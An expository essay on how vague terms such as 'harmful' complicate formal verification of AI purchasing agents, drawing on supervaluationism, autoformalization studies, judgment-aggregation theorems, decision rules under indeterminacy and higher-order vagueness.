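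The program correctly classified all 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas in a benchmark where half the pairs contained one deliberate error. It also agreed with the reference answer on 99.7 percent of 3,000 formulas that language models wrote for the same benchmark. But on another benchmark, ProofWriter, it certified only 77.8 percent of the correct translations and abstained on the rest. When Clark and Katz required a certificate for every sentence in a reasoning problem, every answer was correct, but only 25.5 percent of the ProofWriter questions were answered.

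Accepting one matching reading is reasonable for checking a translation, but not for verifying a system. The sentence "A manager approved every payment" can mean that one manager approved them all, or that each payment had some manager's approval. FOL-Proof could certify the formula for the second reading. If the purchasing agent makes two payments and a different manager approves each, a verifier could prove that formula, although the sentence is false on the first reading. To apply the supervaluationist condition, an engineer would have to check the system against every reading in the pool.

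That pool may contain readings that few speakers would intend. In five of its ten disagreements with the benchmark, FOL-Proof accepted a formula in which "Some A is not B" means that no A is B. The grammar permits this reading, but research on language suggests that people don't normally understand such sentences that way. An extra reading can lead FOL-Proof to accept a wrong formula, and it could make a verifier that checks every reading fail a good system.

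### A vague word inside a single symbol

All these systems can miss vagueness if a formula represents a vague word by one undefined symbol. A section of the Virginia code lists several kinds of aggressive driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Saha and colleagues found that NeuroSTAR reduced the section to a formula meaning only that "aggressive driving" never occurs. Four generators could all produce that formula without defining how close counts as following too closely.

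Under a similar dialysis requirement, the machine must bypass the dialyzer if the concentration of the dialysing fluid is "incorrect". Hall and Eiers report that the clarified version of this requirement produced five matching translations. That version specifies what bypassing involves but still leaves "incorrect" undefined.

FOL-Proof matches symbols by name and grammatical form, so it can check whether "harmful" is in the right place in a formula but not what it means. If a language model replaced "harmful" with "costs at least 100 euros", the program would not treat the two as equivalent.

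Translating a formula back into English doesn't solve this problem either. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translate a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on two Texas legal codes and treat equivalence as evidence of a faithful translation. But if the first step turns "harmful loss" into "a loss of at least 100 euros", the English version and the second formula would probably contain the same figure. The check would then pass whether the first step had chosen 100 euros or 150.

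An engineer who wants several definitions of harm therefore has to ask for them explicitly. The translators would need to define "harmful" using things the model records, such as the amount lost and whether the user recovers it.

### Sampled definitions and the admissible set

Even then, disagreement among the definitions could come from vagueness or from bad translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) treats unfaithful translation and the ambiguity of language as separate challenges, but a count of how often formulas differ does not distinguish them.

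The cases on which formulas differ can help to separate mistaken definitions from acceptable ones. Suppose three models set the threshold for harm at 100, 150 and 1,500 euros. A solver can find a loss of 1,000 euros that is harmful under the first two definitions but not the third. Since everyone agrees that this loss is harmful, the third definition is a mistake. The first two differ over a loss of 120 euros, which is a borderline case, so both should stay. This procedure is inferred from Fine's requirement about clear cases and Hall and Eiers's use of a solver. Whoever has the authority to fix the set of definitions still decides which cases are clear.

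Agreement is harder to interpret, because models can share a bias. He and colleagues found that all five of their judges leaned towards broad readings on average. For the rule about minimizing existential risks, broad readings dominated completely. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that all four of their generators can produce the same wrong formula, in which case NeuroSTAR stops because no run distinguishes the candidates. Saha and colleagues accept this risk because, in their tests, the generators were much more likely to all be right than to all be wrong together. That argument is reasonable when a sentence has one correct translation. But if four models all set the threshold for "harmful" at 100 euros, that would not show that a threshold of 50 euros is inadmissible.

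Sampling can also miss admissible definitions by chance. Suppose the purchasing agent's worst loss is 80 euros, so that it fails at the 3,001 thresholds from 50 to 80 euros. If a language model chose evenly among all 15,001 admissible thresholds, the probability that five samples would all miss the failing ones is

(12,000/15,001)⁵ ≈ 0.33

The agent would therefore pass about one time in three. With 14 samples, that probability falls below 5 percent. But a language model is unlikely to choose evenly. If it nearly always answers "100 euros", more samples will hardly help, whereas a single check at 50 euros finds the failure.

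According to the survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), checking the meaning of a translation is an open challenge, and some methods take a majority vote among the candidates. For harm, a vote could discard the one strict definition that the system fails. It would be better to treat each sampled definition as a proposal that people can accept or reject.

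## How restrictive full agreement is, and what weaker rules lose

A verified agent must avoid every run that is harmful under any admissible definition. Each definition that people accept into the set therefore adds its own restrictions to those already in place.

If the definitions differ only in their threshold, the agent only has to satisfy the strictest one, which means keeping every loss below 50 euros. Even this is quite restrictive, since the agent can't order a 60-euro coat from a shop that gives no refunds unless the verifier can prove that the coat will arrive. Definitions that differ in structure can be far more restrictive together than any of them is alone. Suppose each one rules out 5 percent of the purchases an agent could make, independently of the others. Ten such definitions leave about 60 percent of purchases, and fifty leave less than 8 percent.

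Enlarging the set can only remove definite verdicts. Both "verified" and "refuted" require all the definitions to agree, just as the definite values in *From Knowledge to Conjectures* require all completions of a partial description to agree, and agreement is harder to reach among more of them. If every definition in *P* is also in a larger set *P*′, then

verified over P′ → verified over P

refuted over P′ → refuted over P

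Under full agreement, adding definitions can change a verdict of "verified" or "refuted" to "indeterminate", but it can't change an indeterminate verdict. A larger set of definitions reduces the risk of giving users a false certificate, but it also makes bad systems harder to refute.

Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, mentions a principle that could justify such a strict standard. "Moral safety" says that if it is wrong to bring about an outcome, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. One might extend this from risk to vagueness and get the verification condition as a rule of conduct: if harming people is wrong, so is doing anything that isn't determinately harmless.

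*Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (2015) disputes the supervaluationist's insistence that a claim hold under every way of classifying borderline cases. It grants that this is the right test for what is true under all classifications, but argues that one can be equally interested in what is true under some of them, or under one. For harm, the right test plausibly depends on who will rely on the result. A user who buys an agent for herself can pick the definition she cares about, while a company that certifies an agent for a million strangers doesn't know which definitions they hold.

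### A payment that no policy can get right

Sometimes full agreement is impossible. Suppose the user tells the agent to pay a seller 120 euros, but the agent has discovered that the seller will never deliver. The agent can allow the payment or block it. The admissible set contains two definitions. Definition 1 has a threshold of 100 euros and doesn't count blocking as harm. Definition 2 has a threshold of 150 euros and does count blocking as harm, because it overrides the user's decision about her own money.

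| | Definition 1 | Definition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the payment | harmful | not harmful |
| Block the payment | not harmful | harmful |

An agent that always allows such payments fails Definition 1, and an agent that always blocks them fails Definition 2, so both are indeterminate. But an agent that tosses a coin for each payment has runs of both kinds, so it fails both definitions and is refuted.

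If the loss is below 100 euros, allowing the payment passes both definitions. If it is 150 euros or more, allowing the payment fails both, so blocking is better, though it still fails Definition 2. Each option fails exactly one definition only when the loss is at least 100 euros but less than 150.

"Some policy is harmless" is true under both definitions, although no particular policy is harmless under both. The sorites paradox has the same odd structure. A philosopher can accept this in the sorites, but the agent still has to decide what to do with the payment.

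The two definitions reflect different values: protecting the user's money and respecting her choices. Williams argues in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values* that choosing between conflicting values is a form of choice under indeterminacy. The philosopher Ruth Chang noticed that small improvements don't settle such choices. If the agent could reduce the loss from 120 euros to 119.99, allowing the payment would be slightly better, but hardly anyone who was torn would find the saved cent decisive. If the two options had been exactly equally bad, a cent would have been enough to settle the choice.

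### Ways out

One response is to narrow the set of definitions. Someone with the authority could decide that "harm" in this specification excludes being overruled by one's own software. This removes Definition 2, so an agent that blocks the payment can be verified. The certificate would then not account for users who feel harmed when software overrules them, so it should list the exclusion.

The agent could instead warn the user and ask her to confirm. This adds a third action to the model, much as Bob did when he argued that the self-driving car could have alerted him. It works only if the definitions don't attribute to the agent a loss that a warned user chose. If Definition 1 counts every loss of 100 euros or more as harm, whoever chose it, the run in which she confirms is still harmful. If she doesn't answer before the payment is due, the agent must still allow or block it by default.

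Changing the system can remove the dilemma. If the agent pays through an escrow service, which holds the money until the goods arrive, it neither loses the 120 euros nor blocks the payment. This satisfies both definitions without changing the meaning of "harm". But escrow costs money, and not every seller accepts it.

The remaining option is a weaker guarantee. The developer could publish the table and let buyers choose between an agent that allows such payments and one that blocks them. This is honest and may be enough for many products.

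Some weak guarantees are easy to adopt by accident. Williams points out that if borderline statements are neither true nor false, a rule against breaking promises differs from a rule against making it *true* that you break a promise. Similarly, "cause no harm" differs from "never make it true that you have caused harm". The second rule amounts to the laxer test, and the agent that always loses 199 euros passes it.

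### Choosing between indeterminate options

Philosophers have studied what to do when it is indeterminate which action is right. In an example that Williams adapts, you told Mary at a party that you would vote for her, and you now think Fred's policies are much better. You remember exactly what you said, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so what you said is a borderline case of promising. Suppose you ought to vote for Mary only if you promised. Then it is indeterminate whether you ought to vote for her.

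Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, applies supervaluationism to such questions. The theory concerns people whose beliefs fit a whole set of probability functions. It classes actions as determinately permissible, determinately impermissible or indeterminate, in parallel with the three verdicts. It describes the problem of the 120-euro payment accurately but gives the agent no guidance on what to do.

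Williams wants a rule that people can follow. Someone faced with two options can follow the advice "do either" but not "do neither", so Williams permits any option that is not determinately impermissible. Here, that includes both allowing and blocking. He argues that nobody can criticize the choice without first taking a side on the indeterminate question.

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), Williams argues that a rational agent makes an arbitrary choice about how to resolve the indeterminacy, and that this choice constrains its later ones. Suppose that cancelling or reinstating a scheduled payment costs 10 euros each time. An agent that cancels the payment because of Definition 1 and later reinstates it because of Definition 2 leaves the user 20 euros poorer with the same payment scheduled. A developer may therefore toss a coin once to choose between the definitions, before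 building the agent, but the agent shouldn't toss one for each payment.

On its own, the rule is too permissive. Williams imagines having promised to bring something blue to a bowerbird, which likes blue objects. A plastic spoon is clearly blue, and a plastic fork is a borderline greenish blue. Neither choice is determinately wrong, but one should obviously bring the spoon. Williams replies that a moral person will bring the spoon because that is the only reliable way of doing the right thing. By the same reasoning, an agent that can use escrow should use it.

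Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, gives a counterexample that this reply doesn't cover, because none of the options is determinately permissible. In a case with the same structure, the agent could also allow the payment and add a pointless 20-euro fee. The total loss of 140 euros is still harmless under Definition 2, so the rule permits it. But the fee makes a harmful result worse under Definition 1 and brings no benefit under Definition 2. Bales calls such an option "indeterminacy-dominated" because some alternative is at least as good under every definition and better under at least one. Nobody should choose a dominated option, but a verifier that reports only "indeterminate" gives the same result for the payment with or without the fee.

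### Putting the definitions to a vote

A regulator might prefer a rule that gives a definite answer more often, such as accepting whatever most definitions support. The system from the earlier example has two bad runs, one with a recoverable loss of 160 euros and one with a permanent loss of 60 euros. This time, there are three definitions of harm.

| Definition of harm | The 160-euro loss is harmless | The 60-euro loss is harmless | Both losses are harmless |
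|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss of at least 150 euros | false | true | false |
| Permanent loss of at least 50 euros | true | false | false |
| Permanent loss of at least 100 euros | true | true | true |
| **Majority** | true | true | false |

Each loss is harmless under a majority of the definitions, but the claim that both are harmless is false under a majority. Majority rule therefore produces a contradiction even though each definition is consistent. List and colleagues use the same pattern of truth values to show how majority rule can go wrong.

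A regulator can judge their five conditions, which, as they prove, only supervaluationism meets, by what might happen without each one.

| Condition | Requirement | Risk for a certificate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of classical verdicts | The rule breaks down when someone admits a new kind of definition |
| Consequence-closed truth | Whatever follows from accepted sentences is also accepted | Every part passes, but the whole doesn't |
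| Global unanimity preservation | If all definitions agree on every sentence, the result matches them | A system fails although every definition passes it |
| Sentence-wise independence | The result for a sentence depends only on the definitions' verdicts on that sentence | The result depends on which other sentences someone chose to consider |
| Sensitivity | Every definition makes a difference in some situation | A definition is in the set but has no effect |

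The proof concerns which groups of definitions are enough to get a sentence accepted. A group is a "winning coalition" for a sentence if the rule accepts the sentence whenever it is true under every definition in the group and no others.

1. By independence, a list of the winning coalitions for each sentence describes the rule completely.
2. Because the rule must accept all consequences of what it accepts, a coalition that wins for one sentence must win for every sentence.
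3. If two coalitions win, so does their overlap. Suppose one coalition makes "A is harmless" true and the other makes "B is harmless" true. The rule accepts both sentences, so it must accept "A and B are harmless", which is true only under the definitions that belong to both coalitions.
4. With finitely many definitions, the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition. It can't be empty, because an empty winning coalition would let the rule accept a sentence that no definition makes true. The rule accepts exactly the sentences that all members of this smallest coalition make true.
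5. A definition outside the smallest coalition would never affect the result. By sensitivity, there is no such definition, so the rule accepts a sentence only if every definition makes it true.

Majority rule fails at the third step. In the example, the second and third definitions form a majority, and so do the first and third. The two majorities share only the third definition, which is not a majority by itself.

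The theorem also holds for infinitely many definitions, but sensitivity must then exclude more rules. Suppose the threshold can be any real number from 50 to 200. The rule "accept whatever is true under all but finitely many thresholds" meets the first four conditions, yet it would pass an agent that sometimes loses exactly 50 euros, because this agent fails at only one threshold. Sensitivity excludes the rule because no single threshold can change its result.

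### How high a quota has to be

Requiring more than a simple majority can prevent contradictions. List and colleagues call a set of sentences minimally inconsistent if the sentences contradict each other but would stop doing so if any one of them were removed. Let *k* be the size of the largest such set among the sentences under consideration. The accepted sentences are always consistent if the quota, the share of definitions that must support a sentence, is above

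(k − 1)/k

To see why, suppose the rule accepted *k* sentences that contradict each other. Fewer than 1/*k* of the definitions reject each sentence, so at least one definition must accept all *k*. This is impossible because each definition is consistent.

In the example with two losses, "the 160-euro loss is harmless", "the 60-euro loss is harmless" and "they are not both harmless" form a minimally inconsistent set. If *k* is 3, the quota must be above two thirds, so with three definitions, all three must agree.

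The required quota rises with the number of runs. Suppose there are ten runs and ten definitions, and each definition counts a different run as harmful. Each run is harmless under 90 percent of the definitions, but all ten definitions agree that some run is harmful. A quota of 90 percent therefore accepts eleven sentences that cannot all be true. To rule out every contradiction of this kind among ten runs, the quota must be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. With 1,000 runs it must be above 1,000/1,001, which requires all the definitions to agree unless there are more than 1,001 of them.

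A verifier needs more than consistency. If we add ten more definitions that count none of the ten runs as harmful, each run is harmless under 95 percent of the definitions. With a 95 percent quota, the regulator therefore accepts "this run is harmless" for each of the ten runs. But "none of the ten runs is harmful" is true under only half the definitions, so the regulator can't accept it. The accepted sentences are consistent, yet the regulator has approved every run and can't approve the system. List and colleagues point out that only a quota of 100 percent, which is supervaluationism, guarantees that the consequences of accepted sentences are accepted too.

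### Which conditions a regulator needs

Unanimity preservation is hard to give up, and List and colleagues find that dropping it allows only uninteresting rules. Dropping sensitivity gains little, because the resulting rule still demands full agreement within a smaller group of definitions. The regulator has then narrowed the set of definitions without announcing it.

Giving up independence allows more rules. Under a "premise-based" rule, the regulator takes a vote on certain basic sentences and derives everything else by logic. If the basic sentences are about single losses, both losses are voted harmless and the system passes, even though it fails under two of the three definitions and would have failed a direct vote. "Priority" rules have a similar weakness, because they settle sentences in a fixed order and earlier results constrain later ones. A developer who can influence the choice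 of premises or the order can influence the verdict.

A regulator can most easily do without the unrestricted domain condition, because penumbral constraints already limit how definitions can disagree. Majority rule is consistent if the definitions can be ordered from left to right so that, for each sentence, the definitions that make it true are all on one side of those that make it false. The majority verdicts then match those of the middle definition. List and colleagues suggest that definitions giving a single vague word different cut-offs might fit this pattern, though they call the pattern a very demanding condition.

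If the thresholds range from 50 to 200 euros, the middle one is 125 euros, so majority rule passes every agent whose losses stay below 125 euros, including the one with a worst loss of 120 euros. But this is the same as checking a single threshold, and that threshold depends on which thresholds are in the set. If the range is widened to include every amount above 20 euros and up to 300, the middle rises to about 160 euros, and an agent that loses 150 euros every time now passes.

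Whether a regulator needs closure under consequence depends on how the verdict is used. A quota could be acceptable for a single licensing decision about a complete product, if nobody draws further conclusions from it. It is unsuitable when engineers combine certificates, because they assume that if ten statements are each certified, their conjunction is too.

### Weighted shares of the definitions

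The result of counting definitions also depends on how finely someone lists them. Suppose a set contains 15,001 causal definitions, with thresholds in steps of one cent, and 151 counterfactual definitions, with thresholds in steps of one euro. The causal definitions then have 99 percent of the votes, although nobody decided that they should matter about a hundred times as much. Assigning weights to the definitions makes such decisions explicit.

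Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, give each precisification *e* a weight *P*(*e*), and the weights add up to 1. The value of a sentence α is the total weight of the precisifications that make it true:

sv(α) = Σ P(e), for all e under which α is true

If all 15,001 thresholds have equal weight, "the agent is harmless" has a value of about 0.53 for the agent with a worst loss of 120 euros. A value of 1 corresponds to "verified" and 0 to "refuted", provided no definition has zero weight, because giving a definition zero weight has the same effect as removing it.

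These values behave like probabilities, which avoids the difficulties fuzzy logic has with sentences such as "he is awake and he is asleep". Iacona and Iaquinto also keep classical logic, with the rule that an argument's conclusion can fall short of 1 by no more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls. They illustrate this with a lottery of 1,000 tickets, in which each ticket is very likely to lose but it is absurd to conclude that all of them will.

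Engineers could use this rule to budget shortfalls across modules. If ten modules each fall short by at most 0.01, the claim that all ten are harmless falls short by at most 0.1. In the example with twenty definitions, each of the ten runs falls short by 0.05, and the claim that no run is harmful falls short by 0.5, the most the rule allows. With 1,000 runs that each fall short by 0.001, the bound reaches 1, so the rule guarantees nothing.

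A value of 0.95 doesn't mean a 5 percent chance of harm. The agent may do the same thing in every run, and people who hold the remaining definitions will then consider every run harmful.

Iacona and Iaquinto say that a weight can represent either how compatible a precisification is with the meaning of the words, or how reasonable it is to believe that it is compatible. They give no procedure for measuring either, and they acknowledge that their precise weights leave open how their model relates to ordinary language. Weights based on how often language models produce each definition could be misleading, because language models can share a bias towards one reading.

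### Learning the weights from demonstrations

For some tasks, the weights can come from data. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, consider a robot that has to infer its instructions from examples. If a teacher always puts the dishes on the table before the cutlery, the order may be a rule or a coincidence. They therefore represent the specification as a probability distribution over temporal logic formulas. The distribution can come from demonstrations, as in their main experiment, from instructions in ordinary language, or from the views of several experts.

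They define four ways of satisfying it:

- **Most likely:** satisfy the formula with the highest probability.
- **Maximum coverage:** satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- **Minimum regret:** maximize the probability-weighted sum of the formulas' scores, where a formula scores 1 if the robot satisfies it and −1 if not.
- **Chance constrained:** keep the most likely formulas until their probabilities add up to at least 1 − δ, drop the rest, and maximize the weighted sum for those that remain.

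Despite its name, their "minimum regret" is a weighted average and doesn't limit the worst case.

The criteria can disagree sharply when no behaviour satisfies every formula, as with the 120-euro payment. In one example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 forbid a robot to visit a certain place, and a third with a probability of 0.8 requires it to go there. Under maximum coverage the robot stays away, which satisfies the two unlikely formulas, while under minimum regret it goes there, which satisfies the likely one.

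In the main experiment, a robot set a table with eight objects. Three of them had to be stacked in order, which left 6,720 valid orders for placing all eight. The system inferred 25 candidate formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the correct one was the fourth most likely. The researchers then ran 20,000 simulations for each criterion.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs that broke the true rule | Different orders used |
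|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The robot that took all 25 formulas into account almost never broke the rule, but it used less than a third of the valid orders. This is a small measurement of how restrictive it is to respect many readings at once. When the robot relied on only the most likely formula, about half the runs broke the rule, because that formula lacked one of the ordering requirements.

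The chance-constrained results may not carry over to harm, even though they look like a good compromise. The researchers could count violations because one formula was correct, whereas a supervaluationist denies that any single definition of harm is. The rule also drops the least likely definitions, which may be the strictest. Suppose the thresholds from 50 to 65 euros are individually the least likely and have a total weight of 10 percent. With δ = 0.1, the rule drops all of them, and an agent that loses 60 euros every time passes.

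### Averages and worst-case regret

The rules so far depend only on whether an option passes each definition. A rule can also take into account how badly an option fails. Suppose the agent's third option is to delay the payment for a day so that the user can cancel it. Some users won't cancel and will lose 120 euros, so delaying fails Definition 1. It also interferes with the user's decision, so it fails Definition 2. A panel scores how bad each option is under each definition, with 0 meaning harmless.

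| | Definition 1 | Definition 2 | Average | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Block | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Delay | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The regret of an option under a definition is its score minus the lowest score available under that definition. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work by Regan and Boutilier on policies that minimize the worst regret. Minimizing the worst regret here means delaying the payment, whereas blocking it has the lowest average with equal weights. Delaying doesn't have the lowest average under any other weights either, because allowing the payment averages less than 5 if Definition 1 has a weight below 5/12, and blocking it averages less than 5 if that weight is above 3/8.

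Bales discusses this pattern, in which a compromise is second best under every definition. The rule Bales calls Modest excludes the compromise, because under that rule an option that is best under no definition is determinately impermissible. The argument for allowing the compromise comes from ordinary uncertainty. In a well-known example by Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs to choose from. The first would partly cure the patient. One of the other two would cure her completely and the other would kill her, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should obviously give the first drug, although it is certainly not the best of the three.

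Jackson's example also counts against choosing the option that passes the largest share of definitions. Williams considers this kind of rule the most promising for people who believe in degrees of truth, but notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty is famously wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether vagueness is similar enough to uncertainty for the same objection to apply, and Bales leaves the choice to the reader.

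Those who accept compromises still need to limit them. Bales describes Bertha, who will enter a cabinet from which someone will emerge, and it is indeterminate whether that person will be Bertha. She cares only about herself. She can take 100 dollars now, have 1,000 dollars go to the person who emerges, or have 50.01 dollars go to each. Splitting the money isn't dominated. But compared with taking 100 dollars now, it gains her 2 cents if she is the one who emerges and costs her 49.99 dollars if she isn't. Bales's solution, Cardinal Hedging, adds up each option's value across all sharpenings. The totals are 200 for taking the money now, 1,000 for having it go to the person who emerges and 150.03 for splitting it, so Cardinal Hedging excludes splitting.

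Cardinal Hedging gives all sharpenings equal weight by default, on the ground that none deserves special treatment. Bales also allows unequal weights, for example if the person who emerges is very similar to Bertha. Minimizing the worst regret needs no weights, but like Cardinal Hedging it needs scores that are comparable between definitions, and the meaning of "harm" doesn't determine how being overruled by software compares with losing 120 euros. If the panel had tripled every score under Definition 2, the worst regrets would be 12 for allowing, 24 for blocking and 15 for delaying, so the agent should allow the payment.

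An agent that follows the regret rule with the original scores delays every such payment. Delaying fails both definitions, so a verifier would report that agent as refuted, but an agent that always blocks as indeterminate. Delaying may still be the best way to handle the payment, but a certificate should never describe it as harmless.

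## Vagueness in the boundary of the admissible set

The purchasing agent's verdicts so far have depended on a range of admissible thresholds from 50 to 200 euros. But if a threshold of 50 euros is faithful to the ordinary meaning of "harmful", it is hard to see why 49 euros wouldn't be.

The answer matters for agents whose worst loss is near the edge of the range. Suppose an agent's worst loss is 49.50 euros. If the thresholds range from 50 to 200 euros, the agent passes at all of them and is verified. Starting the range at 49 adds 100 thresholds. The agent fails at 51 of them, so its status becomes indeterminate, although its behaviour hasn't changed. An agent with a worst loss of 30 or 120 euros gets the same verdict with either range.

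Philosophers call this problem higher-order vagueness. *Higher-Order Vagueness* (Bolton, 2018) describes it as vagueness about where the effects of vagueness start and stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which is borderline between day and night. The start of twilight is as unclear as the end of day.

### The sorites returns

Bolton asks whether one grain of sand could turn a determinate heap into something that isn't determinately a heap. The same question about harm leads to an argument against supervaluationism:

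1. "Harmful" draws no sharp line between harmful and harmless losses.
2. Supervaluationism explains this by saying that many different thresholds are admissible.
3. If every threshold is either admissible or not, there is an exact amount at which losses stop being determinately harmless.
4. The way people use "harmful" no more supports that exact amount than it supports an exact threshold for harm.
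5. Therefore, supervaluationism either draws a line that usage doesn't support or leaves its own central term, "admissible", vague.

If the admissible thresholds for harm range from 50 to 200 euros, losses stop being determinately harmless at exactly 50 euros. A loss of 49.99 euros is determinately harmless and a loss of 50 euros isn't.

Leaving "admissible" vague brings back the sorites paradox. A threshold of 100 euros is admissible, and if a threshold is admissible, a threshold one cent lower seems admissible too. After 9,999 steps, a threshold of one cent is admissible, so no agent that ever loses a cent can be verified.

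The word "determinately" once seemed to avoid the paradox. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent*, points out that no paradox follows from saying that no determinate case is right next to a determinate non-case. For harm, this means only that some borderline losses lie between the determinately harmful losses and the determinately harmless ones. But if the line between harmful and borderline losses is itself vague, this arguably only postpones the difficulty.

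Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, attributes the idea to misunderstandings of ordinary vagueness. Sceptics also point out that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders reply that people also avoid repeating "million", because the repetition is confusing, not because it is meaningless. A thesis on Fine's theory, *Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness*, concludes that higher-order vagueness is an artifact of analysing language, not a feature of language itself. That may be right, but the certificate of the agent with the 49.50-euro loss still depends on where the analysis puts the boundary.

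### Sets of admissible sets

Fine accepted higher-order vagueness in 1975 and built it into the theory. If James has slightly fewer hairs than Herbert, who is borderline bald, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case. With D for "determinately", Fine defines "it is indefinite whether *A*" as

IA = ¬DA ∧ ¬D¬A

James is then a case of II(James is bald), which means that it is indefinite whether it is indefinite that he is bald.

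Fine uses a hierarchy to give such sentences truth conditions. If a word is vague, there is more than one admissible precisification, so we choose a set of them. If it is unclear which precisifications belong in the set, there is more than one admissible set, so we choose a set of sets, and so on.

For the purchasing agent, suppose the range always ends at 200 euros but can start anywhere from 45 to 55. In whole cents, that gives 1,001 admissible sets. The agent with a worst loss of 49.50 euros is verified under 550 of them and indeterminate under the other 451, so it is a borderline case of a verified agent. An agent with a worst loss of 40 euros is verified under all 1,001.

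Checking all these sets takes little extra work. Write **P** for the collection of admissible sets. An agent is verified under every one of them if and only if

∀P ∈ **P** ∀p ∈ P ∀r ∈ R : ¬H(p, r)

This is the same as an ordinary check of every definition that appears in at least one of the sets, which here means every threshold from 45 to 200 euros. Each "determinately" that an engineer adds to the requirement therefore only widens the set of definitions to check.

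The hierarchy also changes the logic of "determinately". Without higher-order vagueness, whatever is determinate is determinately determinate. In Fine's hierarchy this no longer holds, although "determinately *A*" still implies *A*.

But the limits of 45 and 55 euros are sharp too, and 44.99 seems as good a starting point as 45. Fine found no natural place to stop adding levels, though he thought our intuitions run out after the second or third. The one alternative he saw to a hierarchy that eventually becomes precise was an intrinsically vague set of admissible precisifications.

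### Determinate at every level

An engineer could try to avoid choosing a level by requiring an agent to pass at all of them. How strict this is depends on how fast the range grows. If each level lowers the starting point by another 5 euros, ten levels bring it down from 50 euros to nothing, and only an agent that never loses money passes. If instead the first step is 5 euros and each later step is half the one before, the starting point approaches 40 euros but never reaches it, ignoring rounding to whole cents. An agent that loses 40 euros then passes at every level and one that loses 40.01 euros doesn't, which is another sharp boundary.

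*Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness*, an essay on Rosanna Keefe's version of the theory, sets out Williamson's general argument that such boundaries reappear. Let D\**A* mean that *A*, D*A*, DD*A* and so on are all true.

1. If D\**A* is true, then every sentence in the list is determinately true, because the list also contains that sentence with another D in front.
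2. So if D\**A* is true, it is determinately true.
3. In a borderline case of D\**A*, it would be neither determinately true nor determinately false. By step 2, it would have to be false.
4. But if D\**A* is false, it is determinately false.
5. Therefore, D\**A* has no borderline cases.

Step 4 needs an extra assumption, for example that if one precisification is admissible relative to another, the second is also admissible relative to the first. Fine's hierarchy doesn't guarantee this. A supervaluationist could therefore reject the step, but would have to explain how the 49-euro precisification could be admissible relative to the 50-euro one but not vice versa.

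Williamson suggests another option for supervaluationists. D\* can be vague as long as they express its vagueness with a new operator in a richer language, rather than with D or D\*. Keefe takes this option and holds that "admissible" is a vague word in the metalanguage, the language in which we discuss words like "harmful". We describe its vagueness in a further metalanguage, which is also vague, and so on without end. She answers the sorites for "admissible" the same way as the original one. Every way of making "admissible" precise has a lowest admissible threshold, but no threshold is the lowest on all of them.

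One of the essay's objections to Keefe is that nobody could express the vagueness of an infinite metalanguage, since adding one more level to infinitely many doesn't increase their number. This confuses the number of levels with their order. A level that comes after all the finite ones is new, even though the number of levels stays the same. Fine had already considered continuing the hierarchy that way, though he noted that the same problem would arise there.

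A more serious objection is that enough orders of vagueness require more categories than there are amounts to fill them. One order needs three categories, which are true, borderline and false. A second order needs five, because each of the two boundaries becomes a category, and *n* orders need 2ⁿ + 1. Fifteen orders therefore need 32,769 categories, but there are only 30,000 amounts from one cent to 300 euros. Some category must be empty, which leaves a boundary with no borderline case. The essay treats this as severely damaging to Keefe's account. She could perhaps reply that a word can be vague without having an actual borderline case. Fine makes that distinction for ordinary vagueness, pointing out that "bald" would still be vague in a world where everyone was either hairy or hairless.

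Even if Keefe's answer succeeds as philosophy, an engineer can't tell from it what to enter into a verifier. The engineer has to specify whether the program should check 49 euros, and "admissible" doesn't settle that if its boundary is vague.

### Words such as "roughly"

Some words make a precise expression vague. *Vagueness and linguistics* gives the example of "2 o'clock", which becomes vague when someone adds "roughly" or "approximately". A specification could easily contain such a word, as in "a loss of roughly 50 euros or more".

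In *Supervaluationism, vagueifiers, and semantic overdetermination*, Eklund (2001) argues that supervaluationists can handle vagueifiers only by accepting a serious drawback. He divides their theory into three claims: vagueness gives an expression many acceptable meanings, these meanings are possible completions of its vague meaning, and to be true is to be true under all of them.

"Roughly" seems to cause the most trouble for the idea of completion. Suppose we make "roughly 50 euros" precise as "from 45 to 55 euros". The speaker added "roughly" to avoid giving exact limits, so it is odd to say that exact limits complete what she meant. Fodor and Lepore object similarly to precisifications of "bald", but the point is easier to see with a word whose purpose is to remove precision.

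Eklund proposes instead that vague expressions have too much meaning rather than too little. This reverses Fine's contrast between vagueness and ambiguity, though Eklund says it keeps supervaluationism's main virtues, including classical logic. If a vague expression still has many acceptable meanings on this view, a verifier can check them all as before.

### Why Fine gave up supervaluationism

Fine himself no longer defends the theory. In a later paper, he proposes an approach that he says differs from the supervaluational one of 1975. Fine (2020) develops it in a short book, *Vagueness: A Global Approach*. The main idea is that vagueness belongs to a range of cases and not to any single case. Carmichael, in *Review of Vagueness*, reports Fine's analogy of stepping stones that are uneven as a group, although no single stone is uneven. By the same reasoning, a loss of 120 euros is not borderline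 in itself, and the indeterminacy lies in the whole series of losses from one cent to 1,000 euros.

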